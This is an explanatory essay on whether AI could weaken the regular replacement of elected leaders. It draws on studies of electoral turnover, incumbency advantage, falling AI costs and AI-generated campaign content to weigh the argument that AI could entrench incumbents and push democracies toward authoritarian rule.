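# Whether AI could end the regular replacement of elected leaders and lead democracies into authoritarian rule

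## What turnover of leaders is and why democracies depend on it

Turnover of leaders is the replacement of the people who govern a country. Monarchs and dictators mostly leave office through death, a coup or a revolt. Democracies replace their leaders peacefully and at intervals, mainly by voting them out, and many political scientists regard this as the core of democratic government. *Electoral Turnovers* (Marx, Pons and Rollet, 2025) opens with the political scientist Adam Przeworski's definition of democracy as "a system in which parties lose elections".

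Some writers fear that artificial intelligence (AI) will weaken or end the regular replacement of elected leaders. They expect AI to help incumbents win repeatedly, and they think leaders whom voters cannot remove will gather power until elections no longer constrain them. Others expect AI to help outsiders. The dispute is easier to follow with a careful definition of "turnover", because the word covers several events that do not always happen together.

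### Kinds of turnover

An electoral turnover is an election that the incumbent, the person or party holding office, loses. Marx and colleagues, three economists, count a turnover whenever the incumbent side does not win the most votes in a presidential election or the most seats in a parliamentary one. India had a clear turnover in 1977. Indira Gandhi's Congress party had won a landslide in 1971, but in 1977 its alliance took 34.7% of the seats against 63.6% for the Janata alliance, and Morarji Desai of Janata became prime minister.

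An executive turnover happens when an election transfers leadership of the government from one party to another. It usually accompanies an electoral turnover, but either can happen without the other. In Denmark in 2011, the governing Venstre party again won the most seats (26.3%, against 24.6% for the Social Democrats), but the Social Democrat Helle Thorning-Schmidt became prime minister at the head of a coalition. In the US in 2010, the Democrats lost the House of Representatives while Barack Obama remained president.

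Alternation is a peaceful transfer of power from one party to another after an election. The first took place in the United States in 1801, when Thomas Jefferson succeeded the Federalist John Adams as president.

A ruling party can also change its leader and stay in power. Jacques Chirac did not stand in the 2007 French presidential election, and Nicolas Sarkozy, from the same party, won with 53.1% of the vote. France had a new president, but Marx and colleagues record neither an electoral nor an executive turnover, because the same party governed before and after. AI might likewise entrench a party while its leaders keep changing, or it might entrench one leader at the expense of rivals in the same party.

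### The argument in four links

Most of the recent debate concerns large language models, AI systems trained on text that can write, converse and produce computer code. When connected to other software, a model can act as an agent, planning and carrying out a series of steps towards a goal with little supervision. A campaign can use these systems to write messages or talk to voters. Peterson (2026) notes in *AI Governance under Political Turnover* that a government can use them to draft official letters, summarise case files and turn policy into instructions for officials.

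The claim that AI threatens the replacement of leaders has four links:

1. AI raises incumbents' chances of winning the next election.
2. Turnover falls.
3. Leaders who no longer fear defeat remove the checks on their power, such as independent courts, a critical press and parliamentary oversight.
4. The regime becomes authoritarian. It may go on holding elections, but voters can no longer use them to change the government.

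Few writers defend the full argument that AI could end the regular replacement of leaders and so lead democracies into authoritarian rule. In *Politicians and Artificial Intelligence Refusal* (2022), Vacarelu argued for the first part. He wrote that only rich parties can afford the best AI, so they will stay at the top, small parties will stay small, and democracies will lose the "periodic change of the leaders" of their institutions. The paper ends with a warning about authoritarian tendencies but does not explain how fixed party rankings would lead to authoritarian rule.

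Two essays on Schneier on Security, the blog of security technologist Bruce Schneier, differ on whether AI favors those already in power. *Algorithms Are Coming for Democracy* predicts that in national politics AI will make the already powerful more powerful, because campaigns with more skilled staff get more out of the tools. *AI and the Future of American Politics* (2025) expects AI to make the biggest difference for challengers to incumbents in safe seats, nearly the opposite of Vacarelu's forecast.

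Other writers start at the third link, the removal of checks, which could happen without any change in who wins elections. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) reports the concern that AI will concentrate too much power in leaders or parties by making centralised administration easier. It adds that voters may struggle to punish anyone for a failed policy when nobody can tell whether an official or a machine made the decision. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin about how AI might help a few people take over a state, the researcher Tom Davidson describes "autocratisation", in which elected leaders use AI to dismantle checks and balances. *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?*, published on Schneier on Security, makes the milder claim that AI gives any faction in power more control over the machinery of government, though outsiders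 can use it too.

Two other versions of the argument, one economic and one administrative, are less closely related. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but grave case in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy so radically that democratic institutions break. Peterson sees the danger in turnover itself, because a new government with bad intentions can inherit automated procedures from a well-meaning one and learn to abuse them without setting off alarms. Peterson's argument requires elections to keep replacing governments. Evidence that AI doesn't help incumbents in elections would badly weaken Vacarelu's argument but leave Davidson's and Peterson's largely unaffected.

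### How rare peaceful replacement has been

Przeworski studied about 3,000 elections held around the world since 1788 and found that alternation has been uncommon for most of that time, though people in long-established democracies tend to take it for granted. As of 2008, 68 countries, including China and Russia, had never had a peaceful transfer of power between parties through an election.

The first alternation is the hardest to achieve. Przeworski divided each country's history into unbroken runs of regular elections, which end when there is a coup, a civil war or some other constitutional breakdown. Within a run, the first alternation took nine elections on average, the second took only 3.4 more, and the third another 2.3. If elections are held every four years, nine elections take more than three decades.

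Przeworski attributes the pattern to incumbents' fear of what will happen if they lose. First alternations are rare partly because incumbents seldom lose and partly because those who lose often refuse to leave. A ruler who has never seen a defeated government leave office safely cannot know whether defeat will lead to a spell in opposition or to prison, exile or death. When Przeworski told a reformer in the Polish Communist party that it would lose a competitive election, the reformer replied that winning or losing mattered less than "what we would lose". Once a government has stepped down safely, both sides have some reason to trust the arrangement, and incumbents become more willing to face real competition. Electoral systems also break down less often as alternations accumulate.

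The averages do not prove that habit alone explains the pattern. The figure for the third alternation includes only countries that got through the first two, and those countries may have been richer, calmer or less divided to begin with. But the counts do show that regular replacement is recent in most of the world, and that many countries had not yet begun it when the counting stopped.

Elections also raise the question of why losers accept defeat. According to Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses*, Przeworski regards every democracy as fragile in principle because it survives only while powerful groups accept outcomes that go against them. In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, he takes up the philosopher Karl Popper's defence of democracy as a way to get rid of governments without bloodshed, and argues that the mere prospect of a change of government can keep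 conflict peaceful.

A simplified calculation brings out the logic. Suppose that holding office is worth V to a party that has just lost, that its chance of winning next time is p, and that it values the future at a fraction d of the present. Suppose too that resisting the result, by force or by sabotage, would be worth R after all costs and risks. Counting time in opposition as worth nothing, the party does better to accept defeat when

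d × p × V > R.

If AI made incumbents nearly unbeatable, p would fall towards zero, and so would the left side. The opposition would then have little reason to accept the result except that resistance would probably fail, and dictatorships can have that kind of peace too. The chance of turnover therefore matters even when incumbents keep winning, because a party can accept three defeats in a row if it believes it could win the fourth election.

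### What a change of government does

Besides keeping the peace, turnover may lead to better government. This benefit is not obvious, because experience is useful in governing and a new government can bring instability and untrained staff. To measure it, Marx and colleagues collected the results of 3,985 national elections held between 1946 and 2018. In 2,488 of them, across 201 countries, they could identify an incumbent and measure the margin of victory or defeat.

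Simply comparing countries that changed their government with countries that kept it would mislead, since voters often throw governments out in bad times and the bad times may go on afterwards. The three economists instead used a close-election comparison, which statisticians call regression discontinuity. When an incumbent wins or loses by a sliver, small accidents can decide the matter, so countries just on either side of the line should be alike in other respects. The equation is

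ΔY = α + β₁X + β₂XT + γT + ε.

X is the best challenger's lead over the incumbent, which is negative when the incumbent wins. T is 1 if the challenger came out ahead and 0 if not. ΔY is the change in some outcome, such as inflation, from the year before the election to the average of the four years after it, and ε is everything else. In effect, the method fits one line to the incumbents' victories and another to their defeats. The aim is to estimate γ, the gap between the two lines where X is zero.

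An incumbent's defeat improved an index of economic performance by 0.27 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much a quantity varies across cases). It raised a broader index, which also covered human development and the quality of democracy, by 0.28. Most of the economic gain came from lower inflation (0.43) and more trade (0.25). The effect on growth in income per head was 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero, so the gains reflect steadier economic management and openness more than faster growth. They started small and grew until about the third year.

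Rigged elections could bias such a comparison. If incumbents manipulated close counts, the data would contain too few narrow defeats. Marx and colleagues found no such shortage in the full sample. They found one among elections that experts had judged not free and fair, but the main results held when they excluded those elections.

Turnover may help for two reasons. First, new leaders change policy more, in no consistent political direction, and the changes seem to address the country's particular problems. Turnover reduced inflation by 0.92 standard deviations where it had been high and had almost no effect where it had been low. Second, new leaders need to build a reputation, while leaders late in their tenure have less to gain from effort and have had longer to learn how to profit from the job. Measures of perceived corruption improved by 0.16 to 0.44 standard deviations after turnovers.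 There was little evidence that winning challengers were more able than the incumbents who survived, at least judging by how they did at the following election.

A result drawn from close races may not hold for others. An incumbent who barely survives may be unusually weak, or may expect to lose next time and stop trying. Marx and colleagues tested for this in several ways:

- They looked at incumbents who were unlucky, facing the voters when world oil prices had moved against their country. Turnover still helped, by 0.13 to 0.19 standard deviations.
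- They used a method that relies on background characteristics to compare elections with margins of up to ten percentage points. The gain in the general index was 0.16 to 0.18.
- They compared all elections directly, landslides included. The association stayed positive but shrank. For executive turnovers it came to 0.07 on the general index, against 0.34 in the close-election comparison.

The benefit therefore seems to extend beyond very close elections, though it is smaller when margins are wider. The study's implications for AI are less certain. Narrowly re-elected leaders in these data often have good reason to expect defeat next time, whereas the leader in the AI argument no longer expects defeat at all. Both may lack the motive to govern well, but for different reasons, and the close-election comparison covers only the first kind of leader. It also cannot measure the effect of a whole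 political system no longer producing close races.

The evidence that turnover improves democracy itself is weaker. Marx and colleagues found that turnover raised expert ratings of democratic quality by 0.19 standard deviations and made a sharp fall in those ratings less likely by 5.4 percentage points, though the second estimate only just passes a lenient statistical test. They treat the ratings with caution because experts looking back may rate a country higher simply because it voted its government out. They did not find that countries moved into or out of democracy more often after a turnover. The gains on the general index looked larger in countries with weak courts and legislatures (0.33, against 0.15 where these were strong). This would suggest that turnover helps most where little else restrains a leader, but the difference could be due to chance.

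### Parties that keep winning and leaders who rotate

A country can remain a democracy for decades with almost no turnover of the party in power. In Sweden, the Social Democrats led the government from 1932 to 1976, apart from a few months in 1936, and one of their leaders, Tage Erlander, was prime minister for 23 years. Opposition parties organised freely throughout, newspapers attacked the government, and votes were counted honestly. In 1976 three parties to the right of the Social Democrats won a majority between them, and Olof Palme's government left office. The Social Democrats were still the largest single party, so a measure of turnover that tracks only which party has the most seats would miss this change of government.

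Japan's Liberal Democratic Party governed without a break from its foundation in 1955 until 1993, and it has governed for most of the time since. The contest was less even than in Sweden because rural districts, where the party was strong, had more seats per person than the cities did. The party could still lose, and it handed over power in 2009 after the Democratic Party of Japan beat it heavily. During its first unbroken period in office it supplied fifteen prime ministers, so Japan had frequent changes of leader but no alternation between parties.

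A country can replace its leader on schedule while voters have almost no say, as happened in Mexico. One party, known for most of the period as the Institutional Revolutionary Party, held the presidency from 1929 to 2000. From the 1930s, each president served a single six-year term and then left for good, a stricter limit than most democracies impose. But the outgoing president in practice chose the party's next candidate, and the party used patronage, control of the media and at times fraud to make sure that candidate won.

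A popular party and a party that cannot be voted out can look the same from outside for decades. Botswana's Democratic Party won every election from independence in 1966 until 2024, mostly in conditions that observers thought fair. As of 2008, Botswana, like China and Russia, had never had an alternation. Nobody could be sure that the party would accept defeat until October 2024, when it lost and the president conceded within days.

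Low turnover is thus a warning sign, not proof that a country is unfree. It may mean that voters are content, that the opposition is ineffective, or that the government has made itself impossible to remove. Telling these apart requires evidence about whether opponents can organise and reach voters, who controls the courts and the vote count, and whether the ruling party has ever accepted an important defeat. Similarly, a fall in turnover after the spread of AI would support the second link of the argument, but the third would still need its own evidence, because Sweden's Social Democrats had little to fear from voters for four decades and still left the courts, the press and the electoral system in a state that allowed their opponents to beat them.

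## How large the advantage of holding office is, and which parts of it AI could change

The argument that AI could entrench leaders starts from the assumption that AI raises incumbents' chances of re-election. Incumbents in many countries already win more often than their opponents, partly because they hold office. The incumbency advantage is how much holding an office now raises the chance of holding it later, other things being equal. Whether AI would enlarge this advantage depends on what produces it.

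### Separating the office from the politician

In the second half of the twentieth century, the party that held a seat in the US House of Representatives kept it about 90% of the time. The winning candidate had an 80% chance of running again and winning, compared with 3% for the runner-up. Lee (2005), in *Randomized Experiments from Non-random Selection in U.S. House Elections*, warns against treating such figures as a measure of the advantage of holding office. Politicians win because the district leans towards their party or because they campaign well, and both still help them two years later.

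Lee's solution was the close-election comparison, which Marx and colleagues later used to measure the effects of turnover. Lee compared seats that a party barely won with seats that it barely lost, and looked at whether the party won the same seat next time. The equation is

Y = α + βT + γX + δTX + ε.

X is now the party's own margin at the first election, and T is 1 if it won and 0 if it lost. Y is 1 if it wins the next election and 0 if it does not. The incumbency advantage is β, the gap at a margin of zero between winners' and losers' chances of winning the next election.

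In an invented example, α is 0.30, β is 0.30, γ is 0.02 and δ is −0.01, with margins in percentage points. A party that lost by five points then has a 20% chance of winning next time (0.30 − 0.10), and a party that won by five has a 65% chance (0.30 + 0.30 + 0.10 − 0.05). Comparing these two chances would put the advantage of holding office at 45 points. At a margin of zero the chances are 30% and 60%, so holding office adds 30 points. The other 15 come from differences between the seats, which the method removes.

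Lee applied the method to House elections from 1946 to 1998. Barely winning a seat raised the Democrats' chance of winning it at the next election by 36 percentage points (published figure, quoted in *The Global Incumbency Advantage*, Descamps, Marx and colleagues, 2026) and their share of the next vote by 7 or 8 points. As a check, Lee compared bare winners and bare losers on facts settled before the first election, such as the party's earlier results in the district, and found them similar.

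Critics later reported that candidates who barely won House seats had more money and experience than those who barely lost, which would mean that more than luck decided close races. The Monkey Cage's *Elections expert Jim Snyder sez* (2013) quotes a broader study that concluded the imbalance was most likely due to chance, and Erikson and Rader (2017), in *Much Ado About Nothing*, also defended the method for House races. *Estimating the incumbent-party advantage and the incumbency advantage in House elections* (2005) raises a separate issue, which is that Lee measured the benefit to the party that holds the seat, whoever its next candidate is. This distinction matters because AI could strengthen a party's hold on a seat while making its individual members easier to replace.

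The advantage of holding office in the United States has shrunk since Lee's data end. *Mobile Broadband and the Decline of Incumbency Advantage* (Guriev, Melnikov and colleagues, 2025) found that in congressional elections it fell from a long-standing average of 10 percentage points to 3. *Do Incumbents Still Enjoy a Financial Advantage?* (Myers, Silfa and colleagues, 2025) found a similar fall in how much a narrow win adds to vote share at the next election. In Congress this gain dropped from 11 points before 2010 to about 4.5 afterwards, and in state legislatures from 11 to 6. It disappeared in elections for governor and other statewide executive offices.

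### Rich countries and poor ones

The advantage of holding office in the United States was never typical of democracies. Descamps and colleagues gathered 94 estimates based on close elections from 58 studies in 29 countries, covering local offices and seats in national parliaments. In members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, winning an election raised a party's chance of winning the next one by 14 percentage points on average. In other countries, it lowered the chance by 5 points. The advantage was 26 points in Western Europe and North America together, while Africa and Latin America each had a disadvantage of 6 points.

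The advantage of holding office is larger in countries with higher incomes and smaller in those with more corruption. One possible reason is that voters who think most politicians steal will turn against whoever is in office. Officials who expect to be out soon then have a motive to steal while they can, which confirms the voters' suspicion. The correlations are strong (0.60 with income and −0.74 with corruption), but they come from fewer than twenty countries, and rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways. Still, a tool that multiplied the electoral effect of holding office could hurt incumbents in places where being in office loses them votes.

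### How national leaders stay in power

Presidents can sometimes postpone elections, which mayors can rarely do. For national governments, Descamps and colleagues therefore recorded who was in power six months after the winner's term should have ended, rather than relying on the next election result. They used 2,709 presidential and parliamentary elections held since 1945. In parliamentary elections, they counted the party with the most seats as being in power.

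Narrow winners were 10 percentage points more likely than narrow losers to be in power at that date (roughly 47% versus 37%), a difference that only just passes a lenient statistical test. About three years after the scheduled end of the term, narrow winners were no more likely to be in power than narrow losers. The average advantage for presidents as individuals was the same size and just as short-lived.

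Surprisingly, winning raised a party's chance of winning the next election by only 1 point, which is indistinguishable from zero. To see how winners stayed on, the four economists sorted those still in power into three groups. Some had since won a free and fair election, some had won an unfair one, and some had held no election at all. No party can be in two groups at once, so the effects add up:

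total advantage = β(fair election) + β(unfair election) + β(no election).

In the most democratic countries, nearly all the advantage comes from fair elections. In North America and Western Europe, narrow winners were 21 percentage points more likely than narrow losers to win the next election. In autocracies, narrow winners were 14 points less likely to win the next election, but 20 points more likely to be in power after their term should have ended. Elections that were unfair, late or never held explain much of the difference. In the least democratic fifth of countries, the government held the next election late or never after 17% of elections, compared with 2% in the most democratic fifth.

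The advantage of holding office is largest in the most and least democratic countries. Voters in strong democracies often reward the government, and rulers in the least democratic countries can prevent voters from removing them. In countries between these extremes, voters regularly punish incumbents, and institutions are just strong enough to enforce the result. The figures for autocracies are less reliable than the others because incumbents won a disproportionate share of close elections there, which suggests that some rigged the count.

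The national advantage of holding office has generally fallen over recent decades, including from 2005 to 2023, but in autocracies it has grown since 1990. Anyone who forecasts that AI will entrench elected governments therefore has to explain why AI would reverse a decline that continued through the first two decades of social media.

### Where the advantage comes from

If capable AI tools were available to everyone at a low price, they would affect some sources of the incumbency advantage differently from others.

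Voters usually know the sitting member better than the challenger, and AI would probably narrow this gap. Mobile internet is a partial precedent. Guriev and colleagues attribute most of the decline in the American incumbency advantage to it, finding that it taught voters more about both candidates, increased disapproval of incumbents and helped challengers raise money. According to *Internet and political outcomes* (Royal Economic Society, 2026), a report on a lecture by co-author Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, knowing more about challengers was associated with stronger support for them, and knowing more about incumbents with weaker support. The advantage also declined sooner in areas that got coverage sooner. *Mobile Internet and the Quality of Elections in Low-Income Democracies* (Yeandle, 2025) found that Malawi's ruling party lost votes where 3G coverage arrived.

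The precedent has weaknesses. Silva (2025), in *3G Mobile Internet and Incumbency Advantage*, a master's thesis supervised by one of the study's authors, notes that practically every congressional district had 3G by 2012, which leaves only a few years for comparing places with and without it. Silva also cites an earlier European study in which mobile internet helped incumbent parties. Myers and colleagues attribute the American decline to fiercer partisanship, since people who vote for a party regardless of the candidate care little about who holds the seat. AI also makes messages cheap to produce without making voters more attentive, so a familiar name could become more valuable if everyone sends ten times as many.

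Services to constituents are harder for a challenger to match. Legislators win gratitude by sorting out a late pension or a lost visa application, and AI could let their staff handle many more cases. A challenger could use the same software but would have no official standing with the pension office. Citizens might use chatbots to settle such matters themselves and need legislators less, but AI seems more likely to increase this part of the advantage than to reduce it.

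Myers and colleagues studied more than 86,000 American elections and found that, up to 2010, a narrow win raised a party's share of campaign contributions in the next race by 23 or 24 percentage points. That gain has since shrunk by a quarter to a half, entirely because of individual donors. In congressional races, the incumbents' advantage among individual donors fell from 14 points to about 3, while their advantage among corporate political action committees, through which companies give to campaigns, rose from 49 points to about 65. AI can write appeals to small donors for any candidate, but incumbents have already lost nearly all of their advantage among individual donors. Companies give to gain access to people in power, and better software for challengers would not change that motive.

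Incumbents also gain when strong opponents decide not to run. Lee found that narrowly losing a House race cut a candidate's chance of running again by about 43 percentage points. Butler, in *A regression discontinuity design analysis of the incumbency advantage and tenure*, compared House members who had barely survived their latest election. Those who had served more than one term did 2.3 points better in the next election than first-term members, partly because they scared off good challengers. Cheap AI would lower the cost of campaigning, which might bring in more candidates. It would be less likely to bring in a popular mayor who would have to give up a safe job for a likely defeat. Parties in national elections gain almost nothing from opponents dropping out, since 94% of narrow winners and 95% of narrow losers compete again.

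State resources include public money, official broadcasters, civil servants and records about citizens. AI would probably make them more useful to a government willing to abuse them. A challenger can rent the same AI model as the government but cannot legally give it citizens' tax records. How much this adds to the advantage of holding office depends on whether courts and officials keep government data out of campaigns.

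Campaign software affects incumbents' control of election rules and dates less than it affects their other advantages. To cancel an election, a president needs a compliant court or parliament, or soldiers who will obey. This control matters most in less democratic countries, so cheap AI for challengers would leave much of the incumbent's advantage there intact.

### Identical AI for both candidates

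Giving both candidates in an election equal use of the same AI model could shrink the incumbent's lead if AI replaces the incumbent's existing advantages, but not if it multiplies them.

Suppose 60% of voters know something about the incumbent and 20% know something about the challenger. If AI lets each candidate reach half of the voters who know nothing about them, those shares rise to 80% and 60%, and the gap falls from 40 points to 20. The challenger gains more because more voters were left to reach. But if the incumbent has ten skilled campaigners and the challenger has two, and AI doubles what each campaigner can do, the incumbent's lead grows from the work of eight people to the work of sixteen. The two essays on Schneier on Security with opposite forecasts differ in roughly this way.

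Even if the first case is right, equal access to AI would even out only the ability to campaign. The incumbent would still have a record, contacts in the agencies, donors who want access and, in some countries, influence over the date of the vote. The record may be the largest of these advantages. Lee (2001), in *The Electoral Advantage to Incumbency and Voters' Valuation of Politicians' Experience*, used a model of individual voting to estimate that about two-thirds of House incumbents' apparent success reflects the value voters place on experience. That estimate depends more on modeling assumptions than the close-election results do. If it is roughly right, voters grant much of the American incumbency advantage and can withdraw it, and AI that told them more about a member's record could increase or reduce it.

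### Small changes over many elections

A small rise in the chance of re-election can add years to a government's life. Suppose a government has the same chance p of holding on at every election. It has already won one term, has a chance p of a second, p² of a third, and so on. The expected number of terms is

1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1/(1 − p).

| Chance of holding on at each election | Expected terms | Chance of surviving five elections in a row |
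|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 3% |
| 0.60 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 0.80 | 5 | 33% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 59% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 77% |

If a government's chance of staying in power after each term rises from 50% to 60%, its expected stay grows by half a term. A rise from 80% to 90% adds five terms, or twenty years if elections come every four years. The same help from AI would therefore lengthen the stay of an already safe government far more than that of one in an even contest. In the data of Descamps and colleagues, narrow winners of national elections had about a 47% chance of being in power after their term. Raising that chance by ten percentage points would lengthen their expected stay from 1.9 terms to 2.3. For a party with a 90% chance of keeping a US House seat, five more points would double the expected stay from ten terms to twenty.

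The average chance of re-election, p, can understate how long governments stay in power. If p were 0.7 in every country, governments would last 3.3 terms on average. If it were 0.5 in half of countries and 0.9 in the other half, the average p would still be 0.7, but governments would last six terms on average. AI could therefore sharply reduce turnover worldwide while leaving most democracies as competitive as before, by entrenching the governments that were already hardest to beat.

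The formula assumes that elections are independent and that p stays the same however long the government has ruled. In practice, p can fall as voters tire of a government and scandals pile up, or rise as leaders use each term to weaken their opponents. A country's history of alternation may also matter, since the average waits that Przeworski found before the first, second and third alternations correspond to a p of roughly 0.89, 0.71 and 0.57.

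### The defeats of 2024

Incumbents suffered widespread setbacks in 2024, when more than 60 countries voted, according to *Global Elections in 2024* (Wike, Fagan and Clancy, 2024). The Democrats lost the US presidency, the third straight presidential defeat for a governing party. Britain's Conservatives lost power after 14 years, and Botswana's ruling party after nearly 60. Opposition parties also won power in Ghana, Panama, Portugal and Uruguay. In South Africa, the African National Congress lost its majority for the first time since the end of apartheid. The governing parties of Japan and India also lost their majorities, though all three parties stayed in office.

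Incumbents had lost 40 of the 54 elections held in Western democracies since the pandemic began in 2020, according to a count by Steven Levitsky, a political scientist at Harvard University (Fortune, November 2024). They stayed in office 26% of the time, and a government with those odds at every election would last 1.35 terms on average. The count mixes close races with lopsided ones and does not compare winners with narrow losers, so it can't be compared with the 10-point estimate. But it shows that a shock that hits every government at once can outweigh the benefits of office.

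The shock was mainly economic. Wike and colleagues at the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, point to rising prices. Across 34 countries that Pew surveyed, a median of 64% of adults thought their national economy was in bad shape. Many were also unhappy with how democracy was working. AI tools for writing and making images were widely available by 2024 and did not save these governments. That is weak evidence about the future, because the tools were far less capable than those of late 2026, and the same governments might have lost over prices with or without them.

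Results in 2025 were more mixed. Governing parties won again in Canada, Australia and Norway, while Germany's chancellor and Bolivia's ruling party lost. Some governing parties had also won in 2024. Mexico's governing party, Morena, won majorities in both chambers of Congress and kept the presidency with a new candidate, helped by the outgoing president's popularity and a fairly positive public mood about the economy. In El Salvador, Nayib Bukele won re-election with more than 80% of the vote after a gang crackdown that most voters supported. He was able to run because judges appointed by his allies in parliament had reinterpreted the constitution in 2021. Until then, it had barred presidents from serving consecutive terms.

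## The argument that AI will freeze party hierarchies

Vacarelu expects AI to cause ossification, in which the same parties, and the same people within them, hold the top positions for a long time. A country can change its government regularly while the ranking of its parties hardly changes. Every US president since 1853 has been a Democrat or a Republican, although the two parties have often taken the office from each other. Vacarelu's paper came out on 17 November 2022, thirteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its forecast about the cost of AI predates most of today's market in language models.

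### Vacarelu's argument step by step

The argument has six steps:

1. Voters always have a smartphone in their hand and seldom a newspaper, so the politician they can see on every screen beats the one who relies on older media.
2. Only AI can keep a politician in front of internet users day and night. Voters will forget a party that does without it, unless its messages are unusually powerful.
3. Most technologies get cheaper as they become common. AI will stay expensive because it is still far from its full potential, and whatever is strong and new costs a lot.
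4. Only rich parties can pay, so they keep the top places and shut small parties out.
5. A small or new party will mostly grow when large parties make mistakes bad enough to collapse.
6. The political elite stops renewing itself, and democracies lose the periodic change of leaders.

Vacarelu gives no data for these steps, and some of them seem to conflict with the rest of his paper, where he writes that the internet has taken away politicians' privacy, that they can no longer hide an error, and that a career can end within hours. If so, constant visibility removes leaders faster than before. The spread of mobile internet in the United States reduced support for incumbents, which is consistent with this.

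The claim about collapse describes politics before AI fairly well. Emmanuel Macron founded a party in 2016 and won the French presidency a year later, after the governing Socialists had lost most of their support and a scandal had damaged the conservative candidate. New parties have often needed such luck. Showing that AI makes matters worse would require evidence that newcomers now break through less often.

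### How fast AI is getting cheaper

The third step is the easiest to check. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises a study by the research group Epoch AI, which covers five standard AI tests in mathematics, science and games of skill. For each test, the researchers looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates over three years. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

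At that rate, a capability that costs a party €1 million today would cost about €77,000 a year from now. The cost falls fastest when a capability is new, by 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to about 32% a quarter two years later.

Other estimates are lower. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a price index that adjusts the list prices of AI models for capability, as statistical offices do for computers. On this index, prices fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, but did not fall in the last six months of that period. When Zhu measured the price of a completed task instead of a given amount of text, the data did not establish any fall.

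| Rate of decline | Price after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold a year | €77,000 | €5,900 | €455 |
| 5-fold a year | €200,000 | €40,000 | €8,000 |
| 40% a year | €600,000 | €360,000 | €216,000 |

The table starts from €1 million and assumes a constant rate. The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. Zhu's index follows the whole range of models on sale, while Epoch AI tracks the cheapest model that can do a particular job. Zhu adds that his per-task data include only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of cheapest options and so cannot test the 13-fold figure. Epoch AI's measure is more relevant to a small party with little money, because it can choose the cheapest adequate model, though scores on science questions are a rough guide to the cost of running a campaign.

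On any of these figures, AI of a given quality has become cheaper, contrary to Vacarelu's forecast. He could reply that rich parties will always buy the newest models, and that these will always be expensive. The size of that advantage depends on how far behind the other parties are. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best freely downloadable models that run on a consumer graphics card trailed the most advanced ones by a year or less. A year's lag hardly matters for writing leaflets, but it could matter a great deal if only the newest agents can plan and run a whole campaign.

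### Why a lower price may not help the poorer party

Campaigns compete for the same voters, so what counts is how much a party can do compared with its rivals. Economists often describe such contests with a formula that goes back to Gordon Tullock. If one party puts x into its campaign and its only rival puts in y, the first party's share of the prize is

x^r / (x^r + y^r).

The prize might be voters' attention or the votes of the undecided. The exponent r measures how strongly a lead in resources turns into a lead in results. Dividing one party's share by the other's gives (x/y)^r, so only the ratio of the two budgets matters.

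Now suppose that both parties spend their whole budgets on AI, at a price of c per unit. They get x/c and y/c units, and the first party's share becomes

(x/c)^r / ((x/c)^r + (y/c)^r) = x^r / (x^r + y^r).

The price cancels out. If it falls 13-fold, both parties can buy thirteen times as much AI, and neither gains on the other.

| r | Share of a party with ten times its rival's budget |
|---|---|
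| 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 76% |
| 1 | 91% |
| 2 | 99% |

Rich parties could stay dominant even if AI cost almost nothing, as long as r is high. This is the best reply to the claim that cheap AI refutes Vacarelu's argument.

The price does matter if a campaign has to buy some minimum before it can compete. Suppose r is 1, the budgets are 10 and 1, and each party must first spend 2 to set up its systems. The small party cannot afford this, so the rich one takes everything. If the set-up cost falls 13-fold, to about 0.15, the parties have 9.85 and 0.85 left to spend, and the rich party's share drops from 100% to 92%. Cheaper AI lets the small party compete, but further price cuts cannot bring the rich party's share below about 91%.

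AI would raise r if it helped large parties more than small ones. A party with records on millions of voters can test thousands of versions of a message, see who responds and improve the next batch, while a party with a few thousand supporters has little data to learn from. Social networks may also favour whoever posts most. And AI can make advertisements cheaper to produce while showing them remains expensive. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, report that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertising, counted nearly $80 million spent on broadcasting AI-made advertisements in the 2026 election cycle.

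Voters' limited attention lowers r, because a party's tenth message adds less than its first, and its thousandth may only annoy people. If free tools provide most of what a campaign can use, a large budget adds little. Voters might also use AI assistants to filter out campaign messages, or learn from them about a small party that couldn't afford to contact them. Nobody has a reliable estimate of r for campaigns that use AI heavily, and it probably differs between a local race that few people follow and a presidential election.

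The formula also shows that the last step of Vacarelu's argument does not follow from the one before it, because voters could still remove governments even if the party hierarchy were frozen. When two parties have equal budgets, each gets half the prize whatever the value of r. Two rich parties could therefore keep replacing each other in government while a third, with a tenth of their money, never came close to power. For leaders to stop changing, one party would have to be much richer than all its serious rivals and also avoid the kind of economic trouble that brought down well-funded governments in 2024.

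### AI content in American campaigns

If only rich parties could afford AI, their candidates should use it more than other candidates do. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber collected data on 12,977 candidates for federal, state and local office in the United States between 2023 and 2025, mostly the top two in each general election. They gathered text and images from the candidates' websites, emails and accounts on the social network X, where they could find them.

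A commercial detector called Pangram gave each of 29,996 pieces of text a score from 0 (no AI) to 1 (written entirely by AI). A language model from OpenAI judged whether each of 104,562 images was AI-made. The researchers then combined the results into one number per candidate:

magnitude = (texts / all items) × text score + (images / all items) × share of images flagged.

The text score is an average in which longer texts count for more. If a candidate has 30 texts that average 0.10 and 70 images, 5% of which are flagged, the magnitude is 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 0.065.

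The tools flagged 7.6% of the texts and 6.1% of the images. AI use rose between 2024 and 2025 in races for the US House and state legislatures. To see who used AI most, Gueorguieva and colleagues ran a regression on the 6,285 candidates for Congress and state legislatures for whom they had complete data. They controlled for the candidate's party, level of office, campaign funding and state laws on AI, as well as differences between states and years.

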